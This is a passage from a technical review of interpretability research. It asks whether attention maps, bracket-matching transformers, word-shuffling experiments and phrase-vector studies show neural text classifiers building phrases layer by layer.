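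| Attention × gradient from the marker | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP (estimates Shapley values by masking words) | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Attention combined with gradients performs about as well as SHAP overall and needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. The Shapley calculation contributes little to this performance. In this version, a group's value is the sum of its words' values, so each word adds the same amount whichever group it joins, and the calculation returns the original products of attention and gradients, possibly rescaled.

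Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trained a small network to convert attention into importance scores. For each token, the network takes 24 weights from BERT's last layer, one from the classification marker to the token and one from the token to the marker in each of 12 heads. It learned from words that people or a language model had highlighted as reasons for a label. After training on two other tasks, it matched human highlighting on treebank sentences with an F1 of 0.398. The best existing method scored 0.350, raw attention 0.327, random choice 0.258 and rollout 0.133.

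These scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Mihaila defends that choice by arguing that deleting words produces unnatural text and that networks can compensate for a missing word. Both are real weaknesses of deletion tests, but a network trained to reproduce human highlighting could mark the words a person would choose even when BERT had relied on others.

### Testing corrected maps for phrases

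These studies judge corrected maps by the effects of individual inputs or by agreement with human highlighting. None of them compares the maps with phrase trees or checks whether the words a map selects form constituents.

Rollout would need an especially careful baseline. Each row of $R_l$ is an average of rows of $R_{l-1}$, so the highest weight a word receives at any position can't rise from one layer to the next. The weights start out concentrated on each position's own word and usually spread. Selected runs could therefore lengthen with depth even if the attention were random. The rows also tend to become more alike, both within phrases and across their boundaries, which would affect any method that looks for phrases by comparing neighbouring rows. Applying rollout to an untrained network, or to shuffled weights, would show how much of the pattern comes from the multiplication alone.

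All of these maps also give each word a single score, which can't distinguish composition from addition. Mihaila acknowledges that such scores may not capture expressions like "not bad".

The Shapley study came closest to examining combinations. One of its versions assigns a value to every pair of words, but then divides that value between the two. In a preliminary analysis of a few sentences, the researchers also calculated Shapley interaction values, which measure the joint effect of two words beyond their separate effects. Raw attention weights correlated only weakly and inconsistently with these values, and the gradients of the output with respect to the weights correlated better. The researchers did not compare pairs within a phrase with pairs that straddle a phrase boundary.

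## Bracket-matching networks, where the right structure is known

Nobody knows exactly which rule a network follows when it labels a film review, so it is hard to say whether a heat map of its attention weights reflects that rule. Strings of brackets are easier to study because a researcher can write down the correct rule in a line or two, generate as many examples as needed, and work out what a network has to keep track of at every symbol.

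A string is balanced if every opening bracket has a later closing partner of the same type and no two pairs cross. "([])" and "()[]" are balanced, but "([)]" is not. The pairs nest much as constituents do. In "the film the critics hated flopped", the subject "film" and its verb "flopped" enclose "critics" and "hated", just as the outer brackets of "([])" enclose the inner ones.

A Dyck language is the set of balanced strings of brackets. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) cite a theorem by Chomsky and Schützenberger to explain why these languages matter. By the theorem, a few simple operations on a Dyck language can produce any language generated by a context-free grammar, the kind of grammar that produces constituent trees. Yao and colleagues limit how deeply the brackets can nest because English sentences rarely nest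 clauses in this way more than three deep.

### Counting and nesting

With only one type of bracket, two rules are easy to confuse. The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that no closing bracket arrives before there is an open one for it to close. If the depth $d(j)$ is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols, a string of $n$ symbols satisfies the nesting rule when

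$$d(n) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad d(j) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } j$$

The counting rule is just the first half of this. The string "())(" passes it, with two brackets of each kind. But its depths are 1, 0, −1 and 0, so it breaks the nesting rule at the third symbol, a closing bracket with no opening bracket to match.

Guo's network, the AGT, could learn the counting rule but not the nesting rule. Because it ignores order, it cannot distinguish "())(" from "(())", which contains the same symbols.

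### Two ways to match brackets

Yao and colleagues proved that transformers can handle nesting up to a fixed depth, and gave two constructions, one of which works from the inside out. At each layer, every unmatched bracket attends to its nearest unmatched neighbours, and matching neighbours cancel. In "([()])", layer 1 cancels the inner round brackets, layer 2 the square ones, and layer 3 the outer pair. A string nested $D$ deep needs $D+1$ layers, the last of which checks that no bracket is left unmatched. This is a pure case of composition as Guo describes it, with short units in the lower layers and longer ones higher up.

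The other construction has only two layers, whatever the maximum depth. At layer 1, every position spreads its attention evenly over the symbols so far. If opening brackets have a value of +1 and closing brackets −1, the average at position $i$ is $d(i)/i$, which the rest of the layer converts into the depth $d(i)$. At layer 2, each position uses the depths to find the most recent bracket that is still open, so the layers do not work through progressively longer spans.

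Yao and colleagues also trained transformers on strings with eight types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. Two-layer networks were nearly perfect on strings no longer than those in training. Cancelling ten levels of brackets at one level per layer would take 11 layers, so these networks must have used another method. Building larger units layer by layer is therefore one way to process nested structure, but a network doesn't need it, even when the nesting is much deeper than in ordinary sentences.

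### A heat map that looked like a stack

Programmers usually match brackets with a stack, a pile from which only the top item can be removed. The program reads from left to right, puts each opening bracket on top of the stack, and removes it on reaching the matching closing bracket. The bracket on top determines which closing bracket may come next.

In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) found what looked like this procedure in a transformer's attention. They trained two-layer networks with four heads per layer to predict the full set of symbols that could come next at every position. In the second layer of some networks, almost all the attention from a closing bracket went to the most recent bracket still open. In "([])", for instance, the most recent bracket still open after the "]" is the "(".

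They then measured how often a network's attention was compatible with a stack, meaning that for every closing bracket they checked, at least one head gave its largest weight to the bracket that would be on top. Networks that received an extra symbol at the start of each string were fully compatible on strings of the lengths they had trained on, and mostly compatible on longer ones. Networks without the extra symbol were almost never compatible, yet they were nearly as accurate on the training lengths.

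The difference in accuracy appeared on longer strings. With two types of bracket and strings of 76 to 100 symbols, the networks with the starting symbol got 93% of the strings entirely right, and those without it got 15%. So the networks didn't need the stack pattern to do well on familiar strings, but the ones that had it did better on unfamiliar strings. It's hard to know how much the pattern contributed, because the starting symbol could have improved accuracy in other ways too.

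### Why matched pairs must cancel

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, asked whether the stack pattern is normal. They also used next-symbol prediction, and started from the fact that complete pairs don't affect what may come next, no matter how many the string contains. After "[", the next symbol can be any opening bracket or "]", but not ")", and the same is true after "[()" and "[()()()()".

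This puts a constraint on the attention in a two-layer transformer. Suppose the first layer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on its type and depth. At the second layer, let $q$ be the query at the position making the prediction, $k_o$ and $v_o$ the key and value of an opening bracket, and $k_c$ and $v_c$ those of its closing partner. Softmax weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the pair's contribution to the weighted average is proportional to

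$$e^{q\cdot k_o}\,v_o + e^{q\cdot k_c}\,v_c$$

One such pair might do little harm, but a hundred copies contribute a hundred times as much and would far outweigh the contribution from the "[" that determines the answer. Layer normalisation can shrink the total, but it can't recover a signal that is a tiny part of it. The two terms must therefore add up to zero for the network to be right on strings of any length.

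The values $v_o$ and $v_c$ are the same whichever position makes the prediction. If they have to cancel every time, the ratio between the two exponentials must also be the same every time. For any two queries $q_1$ and $q_2$ from closing brackets, this means

$$(k_o - k_c)\cdot(q_1 - q_2) = 0$$

This is the balance condition. In words, if one closing bracket gives an opening bracket twice as much attention as its partner, every other closing bracket must do so too. (Queries from opening brackets are an easier case, because an opening bracket already determines which closing bracket may follow it.)

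The condition rules out very few heat map patterns. It fixes the ratio of attention within a pair but not the pair's total attention, which can vary between pairs and between queries. The ratio can be almost anything as long as the values compensate for it. If an opening bracket gets twice its partner's weight, a value of 3 for the opening bracket and −6 for its partner cancel, since 2 × 3 − 1 × 6 = 0.

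Uniform attention, which gives every symbol the same weight, meets the condition trivially. All the scores are equal, so the ratio is always 1, and the pair cancels if its two values are opposites. Take "[()" again, and let $A$ be the value of a "[" at depth 1 and $B$ the value of a "(" at depth 2. The average is

$$\frac{A + B - B}{3} = \frac{A}{3}$$

Only the open "[" is left. If several brackets are open, their value vectors can point in a different direction for each depth, so the average records which brackets are open, and the feed-forward layer can pick out the deepest. The network matches the brackets correctly even though its attention heat map is one even shade, because the information about bracket structure is all in the value vectors, which the map doesn't show.

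The theorem establishes what is possible, and Wen and colleagues also examined what training produces. They trained many transformers that predicted brackets accurately, and most lacked the stack pattern. Attention also varied a great deal from one network to another, even when they fixed the first layer to supply exactly the type and depth of each bracket. Ordinary training produced these alternatives, whereas Jain and Wallace had to search for substitute weights in their text classifiers.

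The balance condition was more useful than the heat maps. Real networks satisfy it only approximately. When Wen and colleagues added a training penalty for departing from it, the networks did better on strings longer than those they had trained on. But the condition relates keys, queries and values across the whole layer, so nobody could check it from the attention weights for one string.

### 270 classifiers and an ambiguous rule

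Predicting the next bracket differs from classifying a text because the network has to track at every position which bracket is open, whereas a classifier gives a single answer at the end. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) studied transformers that classify strings as balanced or not, and reached a more favourable view of attention patterns.

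They used one type of bracket and trained only on strings for which the counting rule and the nesting rule agree. A network could therefore get every training example right with either rule. The strings on which the rules disagree appeared only in a final test:

| Example | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | balanced | balanced | Training |
|)) | not balanced | not balanced | Training |
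|)( | balanced | not balanced | Final test only |

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers with one, two or three layers. The networks also differed in number of heads, random starting weights, order of training data, and strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small. All classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. They behaved very differently on the new strings, where an answer counted as correct if it followed the nesting rule.

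Of the 90 one-layer networks, 61 labelled every new string balanced, as the counting rule would. Another 18 labelled new strings by whether they began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it would have mislabelled half of the unbalanced ones. No one-layer network learned the nesting rule. Two-layer networks tended towards the nesting rule, and three-layer networks were spread widely between the two rules.

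Of the 270 networks, 28 classified at least 90% of the new strings by the nesting rule, and only three classified all of them by it. In most of these results, "using the nesting rule" therefore means following it approximately.

### Heads that track violations

Li and colleagues looked for signs of the nesting rule in the attention from the end marker, the final symbol, where the network produces its answer. They call a position a violation if its depth is below zero. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold puts its weights on all the violations on one side and its weights on all the other brackets on the other. They call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and non-violations.

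Nearly all such heads belong to one of two types. A violation-detecting head always gives more attention to the violations. A sign-matching head depends on how the string ends. If the last bracket is a violation, the head favours violations, and otherwise it favours everything else. These invented weights show how the two types would treat "())(":

| | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
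| Violation-detecting head | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Sign-matching head | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Uniform attention | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

None of the 270 networks had a hierarchical head in its first layer. This is expected, because at the first layer a bracket's vector contains only its type and position. The two closing brackets in "())(" differ in depth because of what comes before them, and collecting that information takes at least one layer. All 15 layers of the AGT are like a first layer in this respect, since each one scores the original word vectors.

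A hierarchical head was a good sign that a network followed the nesting rule. Li and colleagues identified these heads from familiar strings alone, then checked how the same networks classified new strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on more than half of the new strings. However, about a third of the networks that mostly followed the rule had no such head.

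Those exceptions fit the work of Wen and colleagues. A classifier can also apply the nesting rule with uniform attention. For "())(", averaging +1 and −1 over the symbols so far gives 1, 0, −1/3 and 0. The feed-forward layer can set positive results to zero and reverse the sign of negative ones, which gives 0, 0, 1/3 and 0. A second layer with uniform attention averages these to 1/12, and any result above zero means the string breaks the rule. So a recognisable attention pattern is informative, but its absence is weak evidence about which rule the network uses.

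### Flattening the attention

Li and colleagues then tested whether the networks needed these patterns. They replaced the attention weights of every head with uniform attention and left everything else in the network unchanged.

Removing the attention patterns made networks with violation-detecting heads less accurate on the new strings, as one would expect if those heads help apply the nesting rule. It made networks with sign-matching heads more accurate, even though their patterns had predicted that they would follow the rule.

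The definitions may explain this, though Li and colleagues do not settle on a reason. Every new string ends at depth zero, so a sign-matching head always favours the brackets that are not violations. If an earlier layer has marked the third symbol of "())(" as a violation, the sign-matching head in the table passes on only 4% of that mark, while uniform attention would pass on 25%. Switching the violation-detecting head to uniform attention reduces its share from 85% to 25%.

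Li and colleagues conjecture that sign-matching heads could be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or could be useful on familiar strings and malfunction on new ones. They doubt that the heads are leftovers from early training, because weight decay tends to remove leftovers, but sign-matching heads were more common with it.

A hierarchical head might often occur alongside another head that matters more, and flattening every head at once would not separate their effects. Li and colleagues therefore also flattened heads one at a time, and replaced each head's pattern with its average over many strings. Single heads had smaller effects, but the direction was the same for both types.

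The improvement appears when the researchers classify heads by their behaviour on the new strings, but when they classify them by their behaviour on familiar strings, flattening tends to lower accuracy for both types. About a quarter of the heads that match signs on familiar strings become violation detectors on new ones, which may explain the difference. Someone with only familiar data could have predicted the rule from the heat maps, but not whether a given head would help or hinder it.

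### Why familiar data hid the effect

On familiar strings, flattening all the attention reduced accuracy by only about 0.5% on average. Across networks, the effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that networks contain backup mechanisms that can replace a missing one on most data but fail on unusual inputs. They conclude that finding no effect when intervening on familiar data is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

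The counting rule is a likely backup. Every unbalanced string in the familiar data has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network that could only count would still classify them all correctly. Counting requires only uniform attention, which the experiment left in place. The new strings are unbalanced but have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so counting always misclassifies them.

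This matters for the erasure and shuffling experiments on review classifiers, which used ordinary test sets. Suppose a classifier can detect most negative reviews from single words but also uses phrases in difficult cases. Disrupting its attention to phrases might hardly change its accuracy, because most reviews are not difficult. A small effect is still evidence that the network doesn't need those weights for typical reviews, but it may need them for phrases like "not terrible" and "not only… but also".

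Simplified descriptions of a network have a similar weakness. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, then replaced parts of the second attention layer with simpler approximations. The simplified networks matched the originals fairly well on bracket structures seen in training. On unseen structures, the originals were still almost perfect, but the simplified versions made considerably more errors. A heat map is a much cruder simplification than any of these, so even if it agrees with the network on familiar examples, it may not describe what the network does on others.

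### Predicting without causing

Li and colleagues argue that an attention pattern can reveal a network's rule even if the network doesn't rely on the pattern. A network that has learned to nest brackets may leave traces of nesting depth throughout its layers, including in heads that don't contribute to the answer or that make a wrong one more likely. Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) made the same case in an earlier workshop paper, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, which disputes that causal intervention is the only basis for explaining what a model does.

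Li and colleagues compare their method to twin studies, in which geneticists learn about inheritance from correlations across many people without editing genes. In the philosophy of science, they side with instrumentalists, who ask only whether a theory predicts well, over realists, who hold that the things a good theory describes really exist. They think a description that correctly predicts a network's behaviour on new data is already a kind of understanding, and they don't claim to have found the mechanism that applies the nesting rule.

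This standard is reasonable, and in one way stricter than the usual one, because a prediction about unseen data can be shown to be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful explanation differently, as an accurate account of how the model reached its output. By that standard, a sign-matching head is a poor explanation of the nesting rule. The two standards test different things, and a developer who wants to know whether a classifier will handle unusual inputs may care more about the prediction.

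But how much do the heads add to what a developer would know anyway? Li and colleagues tested this on networks that they had set aside. They scored each method by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen other one, so that guessing scores 0.5:

| Prediction based on | Random networks held out | Whole training configuration held out |
|---|---|---|
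| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings here are the number of layers, the number of heads and the amount of weight decay. When the predictor had been trained on other networks with the same settings, those settings were a better guide than anything inside the network. The heads were useful only when the predictor had not been trained on networks with the same combination of depth and weight decay. This case is more interesting in practice, because a developer with a new design has no record of how similar networks turned out.

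The middle row is a problem for reading grammar into the attention pattern. The five statistics include the largest weight, the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, and the average position of attention. None of them measures depth or violations, yet they predicted the nesting rule at least as well as the hierarchical heads did. Attention contained information about the rule that could be used without recognising a hierarchical pattern. Much of the predictive success could come from some general difference between networks that nest and networks that count.

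### Turning statements into questions

In a revised version of the study, Li and colleagues added a task in which a network turns an English statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does") to the front. The correct rule depends on grammatical structure and moves the auxiliary of the main clause, while a simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first.

In the training sentences, the first auxiliary is always the main one. The structural rule, which moves the main auxiliary, and the simpler rule, which moves the first, therefore both turn "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" In the test sentences, a relative clause comes before the main auxiliary, as in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Here the structural rule moves "does", while the simpler rule moves "doesn't" and produces an ungrammatical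 question.

Li and colleagues analysed 79 transformers, each with six layers of eight heads, which differed essentially only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. All were perfect on familiar sentences. The researchers searched the first three layers of each network for a head that gave the main auxiliary more than 0.2 of its attention from the marker indicating that a question is required, on at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found at least one in 59 of the networks.

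Networks with the head were more likely to use the structural rule on the test sentences, but the difference was moderate. Li and colleagues report a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85, which implies that 45 of the 59 networks with the head mostly used that rule, compared with 8 of the 20 without it. Their F1 score of 0.80 is no better than the score from predicting the structural rule for every network, because 53 of the 79 networks used it.

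Flattening these heads had almost no effect. The networks' average preference for the structural rule fell by 0.7 percentage points, and it rose by 0.2 points when the researchers used each head's average pattern instead. Neither change was distinguishable from zero, and all 59 networks remained perfect on familiar sentences. The pattern again predicted a rule that didn't depend on it, but removing it did not improve these networks as it had the bracket networks. Li and colleagues therefore describe the earlier improvement as proof that removing the pattern can help, not as a general result.

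This is probably the most relevant of these experiments to Guo's claim, because the head picks out a word by its place in the sentence's structure. The experiment gives no sign that the network uses these heads to find the main auxiliary and move it, though anyone looking at the heat map would conclude that it does, because the main auxiliary is shaded on sentence after sentence.

### From brackets to reviews

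These networks are tiny. The bracket classifiers have between 53,000 and 153,000 parameters, and the question networks have about 19 million and a vocabulary of 71 items. Li and colleagues warn that single heads and chance differences between training runs may matter less in larger models. Heads that reduce a model's performance do seem to exist at larger scales. *Causal Head Gating* sorts the heads of several Llama 3 language models by their effect on a task, and one of its categories is for heads that interfere with the task. But the study doesn't show that the attention patterns of these heads look like the structure they interfere with.

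The bracket-matching method is hard to apply to film reviews, more because the bracket task is so clearly defined than because it is small. A string of brackets either contains a violation or it doesn't, and Li and colleagues could define a hierarchical head before looking at any results. Film reviews have nothing like bracket depth to determine the right label. A researcher would have to decide in advance which attention pattern counts as phrase-building, and which new reviews a phrase-building network should get right and a word-counting network should get wrong. Pairs such as "not terrible, funny" and "terrible, not funny" would be a start.

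The method also requires many networks. Li and colleagues could link hierarchical heads to the nesting rule because they compared 270 independently trained classifiers, but Guo published heat maps from only one. Even a reliable correlation across networks would only show which rule a network tends to follow, whereas people usually consult a heat map to find out why the network gave a particular text its label.

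## Testing for composition without using attention

A bracket-matching network can apply the right rule even when its attention weights are uniform, so tests for composition also need to look beyond attention. Some experiments change the word order, and others examine the vectors that networks give to phrases or a phrase's effect on the output. These experiments are also relevant to Guo's argument that the AGT's good accuracy was a sign that it had learned to group words.

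### What a plain average can do

Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification*, tested how accurate a classifier can be with no information about word order. Their deep averaging network gives every word the same weight, averages the word vectors, and passes the result through a few ordinary layers:

$$z_0 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad z_l = f(W_l\, z_{l-1} + b_l)$$

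Here $x_i$ is the vector of word $i$, $W_l$ and $b_l$ are learned, and $f$ is a simple non-linear function. The main version has three such layers. During training, the model randomly drops about 30% of the words from each average so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any one word. Like the AGT, it gives the same output for every ordering of a text's words.

On the five-class treebank task, it scored 47.7%, which is 3.3 points below the tree-LSTM and 2 points above the tree-based network of Socher and colleagues. Guo lists its score as 48.2%, a figure from Lei and colleagues. Without the extra layers, the average scored 43.6%. Trained on whole sentences, with no labelled phrases, the full network still scored 46.9%.

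So a network can come within a few points of the tree-based ones without information about which words are adjacent. The AGT's ablation fits this. With only its first selection vector, the AGT scored 48.5%. In that form it computes a single weighted average and passes it through more layers, which is close to a deep averaging network.

Iyyer and colleagues also examined what the extra layers do by replacing the last word of "the film's performances were awesome" with "cool", "okay", "underwhelming" or "the worst" and measuring how much each layer's output changed. The averaged word vectors hardly differed. In a five-layer network, the differences grew with depth, and the negative replacements changed the output most. The extra layers helped by magnifying small differences between averages, which does not resemble combining words into phrases. When a network improves with more layers, this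 magnification may be the only reason.

### Negation and contrast

The deep averaging network should have trouble when the answer depends on how the words are arranged. To test this, Iyyer and colleagues collected 92 treebank sentences that contain both a negation and the word "but". The network got 53.3% of them right, which is better than its overall score. A deep recursive network that works up through a parse tree got 51.1%, a difference of two sentences.

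These figures make both networks look better than they are, because both tend to predict a negative label whenever a sentence contains a negation. When Iyyer and colleagues kept only the 48 positive sentences, the averaging network got 18 right and the recursive network 20. The averaging network treats "not" and "n't" as strongly negative even when given either one alone, so it labels "this movie was not good" correctly but also labels "the movie was not bad" negative.

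The recursive network makes the same mistake on "not bad", though its answer is less negative. One real review praises a film's wit for surviving "not only inept school productions" but also a screen adaptation. The recursive network correctly labels this review positive, while the averaging network labels it negative.

A tree is evidently not enough for a model to learn negation from this much data. The 92 sentences are only about 3% of the non-neutral sentences that Iyyer and colleagues searched, so a classifier could misclassify them all and lose little overall accuracy.

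### Shuffling the words

The averaging network never had access to word order. A transformer does, and Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, asked whether it uses it. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) on several tasks, kept the sentences that each classifier got right, and shuffled the words. One task was SST-2, the two-class version of the treebank. Another, CoLA, was to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. The table shows how many of the correct predictions survived, where guessing would give 50%:

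| Change to the sentence | Sentiment | Grammaticality |
|---|---|---|
| Two nouns swapped | 97.8% | 71.8% |
| Blocks of three words shuffled | 90.6% | 56.4% |
| Blocks of two words shuffled | 88.4% | 54.0% |
| Single words shuffled | 84.0% | 50.7% |

The classifiers can detect shuffled word order, since their grammaticality scores fall to chance. But their sentiment predictions mostly stay the same, and their average confidence drops only from 0.99 to 0.96 when single words are shuffled.

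Still, a classifier that guessed would keep half of its correct answers, so keeping 84% means that shuffling removed about a third of the advantage over guessing. Keeping words together in blocks of three restored some of that advantage. This is consistent with short phrases mattering a little, but the blocks were any three neighbouring words, whether or not they formed a constituent.

Individual words explain much of the accuracy that remains after shuffling. Pham and colleagues took review sentences that RoBERTa still classified correctly in all five shuffled versions. They found the most important word in each with LIME, a method that hides random sets of words and estimates each word's effect on the prediction. About 57% of these words appear in a standard list of positive and negative words. The sentence was always positive when its top word was listed as positive, and negative 94% of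 the time when the word was listed as negative.

The design has two weaknesses. It excludes sentences that the classifiers got wrong before shuffling, which may include many hard cases such as double negatives. Shuffled sentences are also unlike anything in the training data, so a classifier that normally composes phrases might rely on single words for them.

Alternatively, the network may partly restore the sentence's word order. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) tested a similar idea by having GPT-2 guess an order for each sentence's words and giving the result to a BERT trained on normal text. The words alone, in this guessed order, accounted for at least 94% of BERT's accuracy on SST-2. The study concludes that BERT needs its input in a sensible order, but that the real order adds little information because another model can mostly infer it from the words. A bag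 of words may therefore contain enough information for the task even if the network that solves it builds phrases.

*Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) moved the shuffling to an earlier stage. It pre-trained several copies of RoBERTa on different versions of the same text and then fine-tuned them. PAWS, in the last column, is a task of recognising paraphrases among sentences that share most of their words:

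| Pre-training | Sentiment accuracy | PAWS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 93.8% | 94.5% |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 90.4% | 89.7% |
| Normal text, no position information | 83.2% | 57.2% |
| None (random parameters) | 82.0% | 56.6% |

The second network could still learn about word order during fine-tuning, and apparently did. The third never received any information about word order, and lost 10.5 points on sentiment. Part of that loss arose because RoBERTa gained almost nothing from pre-training without positions, not because the task needs word order. Iyyer and colleagues' averaging network, which also lacks positions, scored 86.3% on two-class sentiment, although on a different set of sentences.

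Pham and colleagues also tried to make RoBERTa more sensitive to word order. Before fine-tuning it on each task, they trained it to distinguish real sentences from copies with two words swapped. Accuracy on shuffled sentiment sentences from film reviews then fell from 84.3% to 77.0%, so the training worked. But it did not help the model classify normal film-review sentences, where average accuracy went from 94.5% to 94.2%, while accuracy rose on the other four tasks.

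This evidence concerns the task more than any one network. It makes accuracy a weaker reason to think that a classifier composes phrases, but a particular classifier may still do so.

### Scrambled text and current models

Newer models can also extract a lot of information from scrambled text. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the words in worked solutions to competition mathematics problems and gave the results to reasoning models. The models still answered between 62% and 90% of the AIME 2025 problems correctly.

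When the study replaced the words with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, accuracy was below 3%. Extracting an answer from a solution differs from classifying a review because the answer may still be recognisable among the scrambled words.

The internal representations of current models depend on word order, and more so in deeper layers. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how similar two models' representations are by checking whether sentences that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. The score was 0.47 with intact sentences. Paraphrasing the sentences for one of the models lowered it only to 0.44, while scrambling their words lowered it to 0.22, about the same as the score for a bare list of words.

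In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched nearly as well as intact ones, and better than paraphrases. Through the middle layers, paraphrases came to match as well as intact sentences, and scrambled ones came to match worse than both. This agrees with the broad idea that early layers register which words are present and later ones register how they fit together. But scrambling a sentence destroys all of its structure at once, so the experiment can't show whether the later layers contain phrases, or phrases of increasing length.

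### Phrases made of the same two words

A more direct test is to compare phrase vectors with people's judgements of meaning. Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, did this at every layer of five pre-trained transformers, including BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They used 3,345 pairs of phrases that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. "Average person" and "ordinary citizen", for example, score 0.724. They calculated the cosine between the two phrase vectors in each pair, then correlated the cosines with the human ratings.

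Shared words could explain the strong correlations, so Yu and Ettinger repeated the test on the 410 pairs in which both phrases contain the same two words in opposite orders. People rate "adult female" and "female adult" at 0.812, but "law school" and "school law" at 0.382. If a phrase vector were a plain average of fixed word vectors, both orders would have the same vector, and every pair would have a cosine of 1. A network can match the human ratings only if it represents how word order affects meaning.

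Many correlations fell to roughly zero on these pairs. Placing the phrases in full sentences raised the correlations, but the highest for any model and layer was still below 0.3.

Cosine similarity might be too crude a measure, so Yu and Ettinger also trained a small classifier to recognise paraphrases from pairs of phrase vectors. It did very well, but when they fixed the word overlap at half for every pair, accuracy fell to just above the 50% expected by chance. With sentence context, it reached about 60% at best.

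The models did well on a test of word senses, in which "horse ran" should be closer to "gallop" and "color ran" to "dissolve". However, the test had only 16 phrase–word pairs, and associations between single words, such as "horse" and "gallop", could produce the same result.

These experiments test whether phrase vectors contain information beyond their individual words, as any claim about composition assumes. They offer little evidence that the models build phrases steadily from layer to layer. On the full set of pairs, the correlation for averaged phrase vectors peaked at the first layer in four of the five models. When word overlap was held fixed, paraphrase accuracy sometimes rose very slightly towards the middle layers.

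The results are also limited because many reversed phrases are odd English, and Yu and Ettinger did not fine-tune the models on a task that would reward composition. Sentiment classification rewards representing "not bad" correctly more than general language modeling rewards distinguishing "law school" from "school law".

### Predicting a phrase from its parts

Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, started from the trees. They took 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, split each into its two parts, and tried to predict the phrase's vector from the vectors of the parts. The vectors came from the last layers of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and DeBERTa, another relative of BERT. The formula that worked best in most cases was a simple one:

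$$r(ab) \approx \alpha_1\, r(a) + \alpha_2\, r(b) + \beta$$

Here $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ are the vectors of the left and right parts, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are learned numbers, and $\beta$ is a learned vector. For one kind of BERT vector, $\alpha_1$ was 12 and $\alpha_2$ was 20, so the vector for "green eggs and ham" is roughly 12 times the vector for "green eggs" plus 20 times the vector for "and ham" plus $\beta$.

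The predicted vectors matched the actual ones very closely, partly because vectors in these models all point in similar directions. Liu and Neubig allowed for this by comparing each error with the error for a randomly chosen phrase, and the same formula was still best in most cases.

This is weak evidence of composition, because the formula only adds. A linear sentiment score computed from it would have the same trouble with "not terrible" as a sum of word scores. To get both "not good" and "not terrible" right, a model has to depart from the formula, and that departure could be too small to affect the average fit but large enough to change a label.

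If the departures reflect meaning, they should be largest for idioms, whose meanings don't follow from their parts. Liu and Neubig had three people rate 1,001 phrases for how compositional they are, with each idiom matched to ordinary phrases of the same grammatical form and similar frequency. The correlation between these ratings and the formula's accuracy ranged from −0.05 to 0.19 across eight sets of vectors.

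Another test compared the models' vectors with people's judgments of which part of a phrase contributes more to its meaning. The two matched between 44% and 53% of the time. RoBERTa, for instance, placed "noble gas" closer to "noble" than to "gas".

The study therefore finds regular structure in phrase vectors that has little to do with how people think the meanings combine. It also took the phrase boundaries from a treebank. If the formula predicted vectors equally well for strings of the same length that cross phrase boundaries, the regularity would have nothing to do with constituents.

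### DeepNLPVis and phrases that grow with depth

*A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is the work closest to Guo's. It presents DeepNLPVis, a visual tool built to show how words join into phrases layer by layer in text classifiers. The tool doesn't use attention weights, so it can compare transformers with recurrent and convolutional networks.

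To measure how much a word matters at a given layer, the tool adds random noise to the word's vector there and records how far the prediction moves. A large change means that the later layers use a lot of that word's information. The tool also estimates how much information about each input word is present in each vector. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ in layer $l$, this gives a list of numbers, one for each word $w_j$:

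$$c_{ij}^{(l)} = \mathrm{MI}\big(w_j;\, h_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Mutual information (MI) measures how much one thing reveals about another. At the first layer, the vector at "good" contains information only about "good". If "good" and "movie" later exchange information, their lists become more alike. The tool then clusters neighbouring positions with similar lists and displays each cluster as a phrase.

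For example, one negative review says that if this "sappy script was the best the contest received", the rejected ones must have been terrible. In a BERT classifier with 93.2% accuracy on SST-2, the cluster "contest received" appears at layer 1. By layer 6, it has grown into "was the best the contest received", which the tool marks as positive. At layer 7, information from "if" reaches the cluster, and it turns negative.

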